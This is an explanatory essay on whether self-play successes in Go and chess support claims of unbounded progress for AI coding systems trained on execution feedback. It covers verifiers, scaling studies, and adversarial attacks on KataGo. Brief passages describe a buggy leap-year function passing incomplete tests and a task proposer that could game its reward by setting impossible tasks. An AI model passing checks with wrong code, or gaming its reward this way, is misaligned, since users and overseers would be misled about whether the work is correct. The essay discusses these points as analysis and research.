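# Self-play in games as a precedent for unbounded progress in verifiable coding

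## The argument from games to code

Self-play is a way of training a computer system on games it plays against itself or tasks it sets for itself. Its best-known successes are in board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero became even stronger without studying any human games. They began with the rules and random moves, and learned by playing themselves. Some researchers and investors now argue that language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can get better at programming in much the same way, because a computer can run a program and check what it does.

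Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The rules of Go decide every finished game exactly, so a program can find out whether it won without asking anybody.
2. A program that plays itself never runs out of games, and its opponent is always about as good as it is.
3. Programs that trained this way went past the best human players.
4. A computer can check code too, by running it against tests.
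5. So skill at coding should rise in the same way, and the level of human programmers should not stop it.

The results of self-play in Go are not disputed. A computer can check some code, and some of what people want from code. Most of the disagreement is over whether it follows that progress in coding can be unbounded. That conclusion depends on other features of Go besides the fact that a computer can determine who won.

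### The terms, on one small function

Take a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A programmer writes three tests for it (2024 should give true, 2023 false, 2000 true) and asks a language model for the code. The model writes:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The computer runs the tests, and all three pass. The tests are the *verifier*, which automatically determines whether an attempt succeeded. In Go, the rules are the verifier. The results of running the code, such as a pass, a wrong value, a crash or a running time, are called *execution feedback*. Coding systems increasingly rely on this feedback, as David Silver and Richard Sutton point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the AlphaGo team, and Sutton co-wrote a well-known textbook on learning by trial and error.

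The function is wrong, though. 1900 is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. None of the tests used a year like 1900. A wrong program that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*. The verifier accepted this one because the tests covered only part of the *specification*, the statement of what the program must do (here, the leap-year rule).

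*Reinforcement learning* is learning to reach a goal by trial and error. Suppose the model writes eight versions of the function and three pass, a *solve rate* of three in eight. Those three get a reward of one and the other five get zero. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it writes programs like those three more often. This is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* if an automatic check sets the reward, rather than a human judge or a second model trained to replace one. The buggy function above would get the same reward as a correct one.

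This becomes self-play only when the model, instead of a person, sets the tasks it solves. As *proposer*, it might ask for a function that counts the days between two dates, and as *solver*, it tries to write that function. The proposer must also supply tests or some other way to check the answer, and no programmer is there to notice if the tests omit 1900, which was not a leap year.

### What Go had

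The argument relies on five features of Go. Each becomes a question to put to any case in coding.

Go has few rules, and they don't change during or after training. Both players see the whole board, and nothing happens by chance. A Go program therefore only has to learn how to play well. Is a coding system's environment just as stable, and can the system observe everything that affects the result?

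The result of a game is exact, but in Go this required a formal version of the rules. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher formerly at Google and 1X Technologies, spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo and explained the work in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode of May 2026. When people play Go, both players pass and then agree on who controls what; if they cannot agree, they play on. A computer cannot use this agreement as a reward, so Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a machine can score by counting. The count sometimes credits a player with points that any human would regard as lost, so the program has to play such positions out to the end. The exact result therefore belongs to the formal version of Go, and it was useful because skill at that version is also skill at the game people play. A test suite is also a formal version of something people want, but it can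 differ too much from the real thing, as the leap-year tests did.

Then there is the opponent, who in self-play is always about as strong as the player. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, has a way of showing why this matters. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether it succeeded yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Two equal players each win half their games, and at p = 1/2 the formula gives one bit, its maximum. At p = 1/100 it gives about 0.08 bits, and at p = 1/100,000 about 0.0002. It also falls to nothing as success becomes certain. Two Go programs that play at random still produce a winner, which is why, on Jang's account, AlphaGo never had to start from a success rate of zero. A coding model with a task far beyond it fails every time and learns almost nothing. (Showing the model the right answer teaches far more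 in that situation, −log₂ p bits, or about 17 for the one-in-100,000 case. This is a large part of what a start on human-written code buys.)

Coding therefore needs a source of tasks that are moderately difficult for the solver and get harder as it improves. Silver and Sutton argue more generally that a learner soon outstrips any fixed procedure for generating its practice data. An improving opponent also keeps raising the standard for success. More training cannot make a correct leap-year function more correct, whereas a Go program that beats its current version then faces a stronger opponent.

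Go is also a single task, so people judge the system on the same task it trains on. Programming involves many tasks, some common and some rare, which researchers call a *task distribution*. The tasks a model practises on may look little like the ones people bring to it. When a model writes its own tasks, they can *drift* away from anything people need. *Grounding* is an attempt to prevent this by tying the tasks to outside material such as real code repositories.

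The last feature is that a game takes little computation to simulate. A Go program can copy the board, try a move, look at what follows and discard the copy. Training still took a lot of computation. Patel puts the total for AlphaGo Zero at 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, far more than any other AI model had used at the time. Small programs also take little computation to run, so code is similar to Go in this respect.

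But unlike language models so far, the programs of the AlphaGo family used simulation, which takes little compute in games, to search ahead at every move. They then trained their networks to imitate what the search had found, whether or not they went on to win. Jang gives an example of the problem this avoids. Two evenly matched players play 100 games of about 300 moves each. One player wins 51, and the extra win comes from a single good move that it would not normally have made. A training method that simply rewards the winner's moves has one useful example among some 30,000 and doesn't identify which one it is. To work, such training needs an enormous number of games and some way to filter out the moves that made no difference, according to Jang.

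Reinforcement learning on code is closer to rewarding the winner of a game. The tests pass or fail at the end, and that result is credited to the whole long answer. Searching ahead worked in Go because the number of legal moves is limited and a network can learn to judge a position before the game is over. A language model has so many possible continuations that it will almost never try the same one twice, and a half-written solution is hard to score. Google researchers have tried tree search for reasoning. Jang says "the jury is still out" on whether it can work, and he expects people to come back to the idea. Even with a perfect verifier and fast execution, a coding model can therefore learn much less from each attempt than AlphaGo did from each game.

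### Continuing, passing people, and having no limit

Someone who cites Go as a precedent for AI coding may mean that progress will continue, that AI will surpass the best human programmers, or that progress has no limit. People conflate these claims, which need quite different evidence.

The modest claim is that progress will continue. It requires that more practice keep producing gains, and a rising curve is evidence for this only about as far as the curve extends.

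Silver and Sutton give a reason to expect systems to pass human level that does not depend on curves. If human raters decide the reward, the system cannot learn a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate, and its performance usually hits a ceiling. If the reward comes from the environment, that ceiling goes away. This seems right, and a rater's opinion seems to add nothing when a program either runs correctly or does not. But other obstacles may remain. A test suite written by a person still reflects that person's idea of the job, including omissions such as the missing 1900 case.

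The claim that progress has no limit is false of Go. Go is a finite game without chance. As Jang notes, a powerful enough computer could work out the best strategy from any position, and nobody can improve on perfect play. Today's programs have not reached perfect play (Jang would not call Go solved), and they may still be able to improve a good deal. So the record in Go can show that the limit lies well above the best humans, but not that progress is unlimited.

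The Go results show one system getting better and better at one game. They do not settle whether skill keeps spreading to new tasks without a person to choose them and write the checks. This matters for code because a defender of the no-limit claim can reply that, although progress on each function may reach a limit, there is always something harder to build. That may well be true, but the reply depends on the variety of programming tasks, and Go had no such variety.

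Claims about unbounded progress are often worded more carefully than they sound. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with "potentially unlimited scalability" in network size, amount of experience and thinking time. The phrase describes the effect of adding resources, and "potentially" qualifies it. In September, Patel (2026) gave the discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* the subtitle "We're nowhere near the ceiling," which, taken literally, implies that a ceiling exists.

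### Who makes the argument

Silver and Sutton's essay is the fullest statement of the general view, though code is only a small part of it. They argue that systems learning from human data are running into the limits of that data in coding, mathematics and science, and that the next gains will come from systems learning from the consequences of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

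They also state the main objection to their own precedent, which is that the game-playing systems of the 2010s never made the leap from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They think the leap is possible now because language models have supplied the breadth, and because agents can act on computers and in the world, where there is plenty to measure. For vague goals, they sketch a reward that a neural network would assemble from such measurements to suit what a user wants, and correct as the user reacts. This brings human judgement back in, which is sensible, but it makes the reward much less clear-cut than the score in a game of Go.

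Silver has since founded a company on the idea, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reported that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It was the largest first round of venture funding in Europe up to that time. The company's plan is stricter than anything in the essay, since the system will use no human data and no pretraining on text, according to Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The model for this is AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding, and they describe the bet as contrarian. The valuation reflects what investors will pay for the chance of success, but it is weak evidence about language models that learn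 to code, because Ineffable proposes to do without a language model.

The boldest version of the claim for coding comes from Reflection AI, a start-up that two DeepMind veterans founded in 2024. In a profile by Sequoia Capital, co-founder Misha Laskin calls reinforcement learning the most scalable form of AI and adds, "There's basically no ceiling that we know of." This claims only that nobody has found a ceiling. Laskin expects superintelligent behaviour to appear in coding first, because language models are already strongest there and software is already an environment that suits machines. The other founder, Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, is more guarded in the same profile. Antonoglou describes "a bit of a leap of faith", because nobody can be sure that the gains hold at ten or a hundred times the computing power until somebody tries it. Researchers led by Meta have gone further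 towards testing the idea. They present self-play, in which one model plants bugs and repairs them, as a route to superintelligent software agents.

### Who doubts it

The objection from software engineering is that real programming resembles a different game. In *AI for coding is still playing Go, not StarCraft* (late October 2025), Migdał compares contest problems to Go because they are small, clean and solvable with pen and paper, and compares work on a large system to StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game with hundreds of moving units and a mostly hidden map. When a service goes down, the cause may be an overloaded server, an outage at the cloud provider or many other things, and the engineer has to infer it from logs and measurements.

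Migdał accepts a good part of the argument from Go. For small problems, models can both set and solve the tasks, which Migdał calls a virtuous cycle. The StarCraft comparison also partly supports the argument, since DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top level of that game in 2019, three years after AlphaGo's match. If coding resembles StarCraft, the precedent suggests a delay. Migdał concludes by calling for better practice environments, which Silver and Sutton could also support.

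Parts of the essay were soon out of date. It said that AI tools were of limited use in large codebases, and cited a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. A month after the essay came out, Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.5. *November Inflection* (2026) treats the month of that release as a turning point, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison describing a threshold beyond which models could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems.

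The part about live, distributed systems held true for longer. In January 2026 Migdał's company, Quesma, published *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry*, which tested 14 models on adding tracing to existing codebases, so that an engineer could follow one request from service to service. Quesma picked tasks that a specialist would find easy. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 29% of them. Stronger models have replaced it since, so the figure is weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026. But it shows that the November jump in coding ability did not carry over evenly to this kind of work.

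Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts self-play for another reason. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that self-play had been attractive because it offered a way to make models from computing power alone, without data, which matters a great deal if data runs out. But he considers its old form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow" because it teaches negotiation, conflict, strategy and some social skills.

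This counts less against self-play in coding than it first appears to, because Sutskever was talking about contests between agents, while a model that sets itself programming tasks is practising programming, even if the tasks have other flaws. In the same answer, Sutskever said that self-play had found a use in a different form, and gave as examples debate between models and setups where one model has an incentive to find mistakes in another's work. A proposer and a solver are a similar arrangement. The general worry that a system learns only the skills its game rewards still applies to coding.

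Jang's position is less clear-cut. He admires AlphaGo because a small network learned to approximate a search that had looked hopeless, and he takes this as a sign that other hard problems may be solvable too. His doubts are about method, specifically the lack of feedback on each step. He also had language models, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, run many of the experiments for his Go project. They were very good at improving a measurable number and carrying out any experiment he described, but poor at choosing the next experiment or noticing that a whole line of work made no sense. Jang thought newer models might simply fix this. This pattern is roughly what the argument from Go would predict, since the models did best where a machine can score the results.

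In Patel's discussion of September 2026, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described how progress could stall even if training keeps working. Models would become extremely good at everything people manage to turn into a benchmark or a practice environment, but a gap would remain between those and the real world. Millidge thinks this unlikely because skills from reinforcement learning already carry over to new tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, agreed that this was how progress could stall and pointed to existing bottlenecks: models have worse judgement than people in some areas and cannot check their own work well enough, so a model that writes far more code than a person still does not make a researcher a hundred times as productive.

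## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero became superhuman

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned a good deal from people. DeepMind first trained a network on millions of positions from human games to predict the move a strong player had chosen. The network then played against itself, and training made it more likely to choose the winning side's moves. A separate network learned from self-play games to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, a search program used the move predictions to select moves to explore, and used the winner predictions and quick simulated games to judge the resulting positions.

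An early version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A larger version played Lee Sedol in Seoul the following March. Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the last game was close until the end, when Lee resigned after 280 moves.

Nineteen months later DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its only input was the stones on the board. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours of training it had overtaken the program that beat Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that program 100–0 in a match played under the same conditions as in Seoul. It ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the older program used 48.

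The usual measure of strength in these papers is the *Elo* rating. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points predicts a score of about 91%. Silver and colleagues rated four versions by playing them against each other and against older Go programs:

| Version | Learned from | Hardware used in play | Elo | Best-known result |
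|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | beat Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games, then AlphaGo Zero's method | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

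Both self-play and a better network contributed to AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It had the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-made inputs. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher, which predicts a score of 87% against Master, and it scored 89%. So human games gave no lasting advantage, and may have been a slight handicap. The team also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network purely to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

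### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero repeated five steps:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v, which runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).
2. Before each move, a tree search uses these outputs to explore what might follow, and produces better move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks a move using π and then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules give the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
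4. Each position in the game becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The 40-day run used a network twice as deep and produced 29 million games. Every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55%.

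The search in step 2 does most of the teaching, so it is worth following one simulation. From the current position, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average predicted result of the simulations that have gone through move a. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. The constant k sets how much the search explores. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

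Suppose there are three legal moves, k is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations (these numbers are invented):

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The search picks B. It then chooses a reply by the same rule, and a reply to that, until it reaches a new position. Suppose the network evaluates this position at +0.60 for the player to move at the top of the tree. B now has six visits, and its average rises from 0.30 to (5 × 0.30 + 0.60)/6 = 0.35.

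If the averages stayed at those values, after 100 simulations the search would have tried A 20 times, B 79 times and C once. The visit counts become the new probabilities, so π is 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01. The search has changed the first choice from A, which the network gave 60%, to B.

Training then reduces this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.10 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. In the example it is 1.08, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.55 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly (0.20, 0.79 and 0.01). The last term penalises large values of θ, which is all the adjustable numbers in the network. This makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. The constant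 c is small (0.0001).

### Why the games kept teaching

The network could learn from the search because the search played far better than the network did alone. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. When the same network just played its most probable move, its rating was 3,055, a little below that of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a similar gap for a much smaller chess system, which had a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 with none.

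The search helps partly because it looks at the consequences of a move, so it can find the reply that refutes it. It also averages the network's evaluations over many positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that a neural network makes odd errors in individual positions, which averaging tends to cancel. The classic chess method assumes the best move for each side at every step, so it can carry the single worst error up to the final decision.

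As the network learns to imitate the search, the search starts from better guesses and reaches deeper, so its moves are again better than the network's. This continues until the search no longer improves on the network's moves. That happens at perfect play, but it could happen earlier if the network misjudges a kind of position so badly that the search never explores it. DeepMind guarded against this by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the search tree and by choosing the first 30 moves of each game with some randomness.

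Playing an evenly matched opponent also helped, because it gave AlphaGo Zero what the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a natural curriculum, with examples that run from easy to hard. The games from the three-day run show this progression. After three hours AlphaGo Zero was grabbing stones like a human beginner, after 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence, and by 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once. It did not always learn in the same order as people, though. It was late to learn "ladders", long zigzag capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn.

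The rules of Go give an exact result, but DeepMind accepted one small source of error to save computation by letting the program resign games that looked lost, some of which it could have won. To keep such mistakes below 5%, the team had it play one game in ten to the end regardless and used the results to set the resignation threshold. This shortcut is safe in Go because it can always be checked against an exact result. In coding, there is usually no exact answer to check a shortcut against.

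### One method for three games

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It had to allow for draws, and it dropped a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. It also dropped the 400-game test, so the latest network always generated the next games. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, which relied on features that human experts had designed and tuned. In the first report, from December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none at one minute per move. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a longer match with three hours per game for each side plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It still outscored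 Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In shogi it won 91% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and in Go it won 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero's famous training times are a little misleading because 5,000 TPUs were generating games throughout. It passed Stockfish after four hours, and its full training runs took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one. In the 2017 version of the experiment, the program played 44 million games of chess and 24 million games of shogi against itself.

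This kind of training has since become much cheaper. The small chess system mentioned above trained for two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2020 the open-source program KataGo cut the computation needed to train a strong Go player by a factor of 40. He added that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars can now be done with a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

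### What the mathematics guarantees

Go, chess and shogi are *zero-sum games*: whatever one player gains, the other loses. For finite two-player games of this kind, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ) = min_τ max_σ u(σ, τ)

where σ and τ are the two players' strategies (which may include random choices) and u is the first player's expected result. In plain terms, the game has a fixed value, and each player has a strategy that secures at least that value against any opponent whatsoever. This is a remarkable thing for self-play to rely on. A program that finds such a strategy by playing only itself has nothing to fear from strangers. Games in which the players cooperate offer no such protection, because two copies of a program can settle on a private convention that fails with anybody else.

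An idealised version of the loop is also guaranteed to reach perfect play. In this version, the program has a table of every possible position. In each round, it works out exactly how the game would end from every position if both sides kept to their current moves, then switches to the best move in each position. After one round, it plays perfectly in positions one move from the end. After two rounds, it plays perfectly two moves from the end, because it now judges the last move correctly. It therefore reaches perfect play in at most as many rounds as the longest game has moves.

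No computer could store that table for Go. Jang estimates that a game can unfold in roughly 361³⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. AlphaGo Zero therefore had to estimate the value of positions it had never encountered, and an adjustment that improves one estimate can make another worse. Silver and colleagues describe their method as an approximate version of the exact procedure. They report that learning went smoothly in their experiments, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect, though no theorem guaranteed this.

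Beating its earlier self does not guarantee that a program is getting better in general. A program learning rock-paper-scissors could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time. Andy Jones notes in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In rock-paper-scissors the ratings are meaningless. The matches against people, Stockfish and Elmo show that the gains were not just the result of a program going round in circles. They cannot rule out particular weaknesses, and people later found ways to beat top Go programs.

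The zero-sum property of Go is hard to carry over to coding. A Go player has to play well to win, but a proposer rewarded only for the solver's failures can succeed by setting impossible tasks.

### Perfect play as a ceiling

Nobody knows how far AlphaZero was from perfect play in chess or Go, but its chess result offers a hint. Its 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws correspond to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale, and that experts believe perfect chess ends in a draw. If so, even a perfect player could do little better than draw against an opponent that rarely makes a losing mistake.

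Observing a program reach perfect play requires a game small enough to solve. Jones used Hex, in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly at these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure the snapshots against it.

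The best achievable strength followed the same pattern on every board. With very little computation, the networks were no better than random. Strength then rose steadily, by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Strength leveled off at zero Elo, where the best networks played about evenly with MoHex and extra compute did not improve them further.

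*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. Playing strength grew as a power of compute until play was perfect or nearly perfect. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo of a program that had solved the game. But strength grew much more slowly with compute than in Hex. The exponent was 0.55, or 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, which means that a player with twice the compute wins about 59% of the time. Nobody has explained the difference. Because board games can differ this much under nearly the same method, their scaling rates give little basis for estimating the rate of progress in coding.

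Making networks larger can also stop improving play well before it is perfect. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero on checkers and on Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. Larger networks got better up to a point and then got worse, even though self-play still gave them exact game results and a perfectly matched opponent. The Oware networks had not reached perfect play, since networks with different training settings achieved higher ratings. Both games end with a nearly empty board, so the same few endings recur often. In Oware, the biggest networks became very accurate on these endings, where even a crude search finds the right move, but lost some of what they had learned about openings. Neumann and Gros suggest that the networks forgot the openings as the training targets shifted, though they do not regard the mechanism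 as settled.

### Whether code has a ceiling

A single programming task, such as writing a leap-year function, often has a limit on how good a solution can be. A routine for sorting five numbers, like those DeepMind's AlphaDev system searched for, has a fastest possible version on a given chip. A fixed set of test problems has a top score of 100%.

In a strict sense, there is always something harder to build. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any checker that never gives a wrong answer must therefore fail to answer for some program, and somebody could always build a better checker that covers that case too. But the improvement might be one extra case that nobody cares about, so the proof gives little reason to think that useful skill can keep improving forever.

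Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show how much depends on what one measures. Suppose a task takes n steps, and a coding system gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task it completes with probability q then has

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, a system has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the figure is about 690. The error rate can never fall below zero, so accuracy per step has a ceiling. The length of task has none, even though both numbers describe the same system. Real errors are not independent, and an agent that notices its own mistakes can do better than the formula predicts. Still, this seems to be the best case for taking "unbounded" seriously in coding.

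This claim is about the measure, however, not about how much compute progress takes. Using one standard scaling law for language models, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate through training compute alone takes about 90 times as much compute. By the formula above, halving the error rate only doubles the length of task a model can finish. Better algorithms and chips make these gains less expensive, which is partly why the tasks that AI systems can finish have lengthened so quickly. An open-ended scale also does not ensure that there is always more skill to gain. Elo has no maximum, but the Hex players stopped improving once they reached perfect play.

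Hex is a small-scale model of what happens when tasks keep growing. Each step up in board size added about 500 Elo to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If this pattern held beyond the sizes Jones tested, perfect play on a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. Progress would have no limit in principle, but it would slow sharply for anyone whose compute did not grow exponentially.

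Hex is also easier to verify at larger sizes than code is, because the rule for winning is the same on every board and takes almost no computation to apply. A program ten times as large needs a new specification and new tests, and a person or a machine has to get them right.

For many coding problems nobody knows the best possible answer, so a flat curve is hard to interpret. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 such problems, including packing shapes tightly and making a program run faster on a GPU. They gave four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt and tracked the best solution so far. They compared the agents with the simplest strategy, starting afresh each time and keeping the best try. If one player makes n independent tries and another makes m, the first has the best try with probability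 n/(n + m). This equals exactly 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in the number of tries. Jones had noticed that Hex players behave much as if they were drawing random numbers in this way.

Several of the agents improved faster than this at first, but by the end of the budget all four were improving more slowly, so fresh starts would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing problem, splitting the budget among three separate sessions beat a single long session by 264 Elo.

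On a problem from an AtCoder contest, where programmers compete for the best approximate solution, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol levelled off during runs of up to three days. Better solutions were still possible, since the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents. Newer models may well keep improving for longer. The agents' networks also stayed fixed while they worked, whereas AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of its search. Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of training on the agents' best solutions.

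## What self-play missed in Go and StarCraft

The open-source Go program KataGo learned much as AlphaZero did, by playing games against itself that could be scored exactly under the rules. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) presented a program that beat KataGo in most games but lost to human amateurs.

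A new program, the adversary, trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not read or change the network's weights. Its search worked like AlphaZero's, except that on KataGo's turns it took the moves from KataGo's network. The adversary started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

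The adversary first exploited the scoring. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a few doomed stones inside an opponent's territory can cancel the points for that territory unless the opponent captures them. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. It then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. KataGo had trained under these rules, though human players would call such a win a technicality. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

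A second adversary, trained against this patched version, exploits a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo surround one of the adversary's groups with a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough for play well beyond human strength. With 10 million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones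 at the start.

Elo ratings cannot describe these results. A 97% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it, yet the adversary loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

### Why the games did not cover it

Large rings of stones seldom matter in ordinary games. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming* (March 2026), KataGo's creator gives an example of how a network can misjudge them. A group survives if it has two secure "eyes", which are empty points it encloses. An eye is usually insecure if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but this rule of thumb can fail when the group forms a loop. A network that has seen very few loops judges them as it would other groups. Wu says people make the same mistake at first but usually learn quickly once somebody explains it.

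Training for average strength does little to correct such a mistake. Suppose rings decide one game in 10,000 (an invented figure). Losing all of those games would lower a program's overall score by 0.01 percentage points, or less than a tenth of an Elo point. Self-play is so informative because the opponent is equally strong, but that opponent also has the same network and misjudges the same groups, so the program might not lose even those games. The adversary steered game after game into these positions, and KataGo lost nearly every game.

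This does not contradict the guarantee for idealised self-play, which depends on correcting the moves in every possible position. KataGo corrected its moves only in the kinds of position that came up in its games.

### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings of stones, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it learned a variant of the attack that worked.

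Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. For the first, in each of nine rounds they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. For the second, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones.

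The table gives the results of ring attacks. Attackers had different amounts of training, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | more of the same | 65,536 | 56% |
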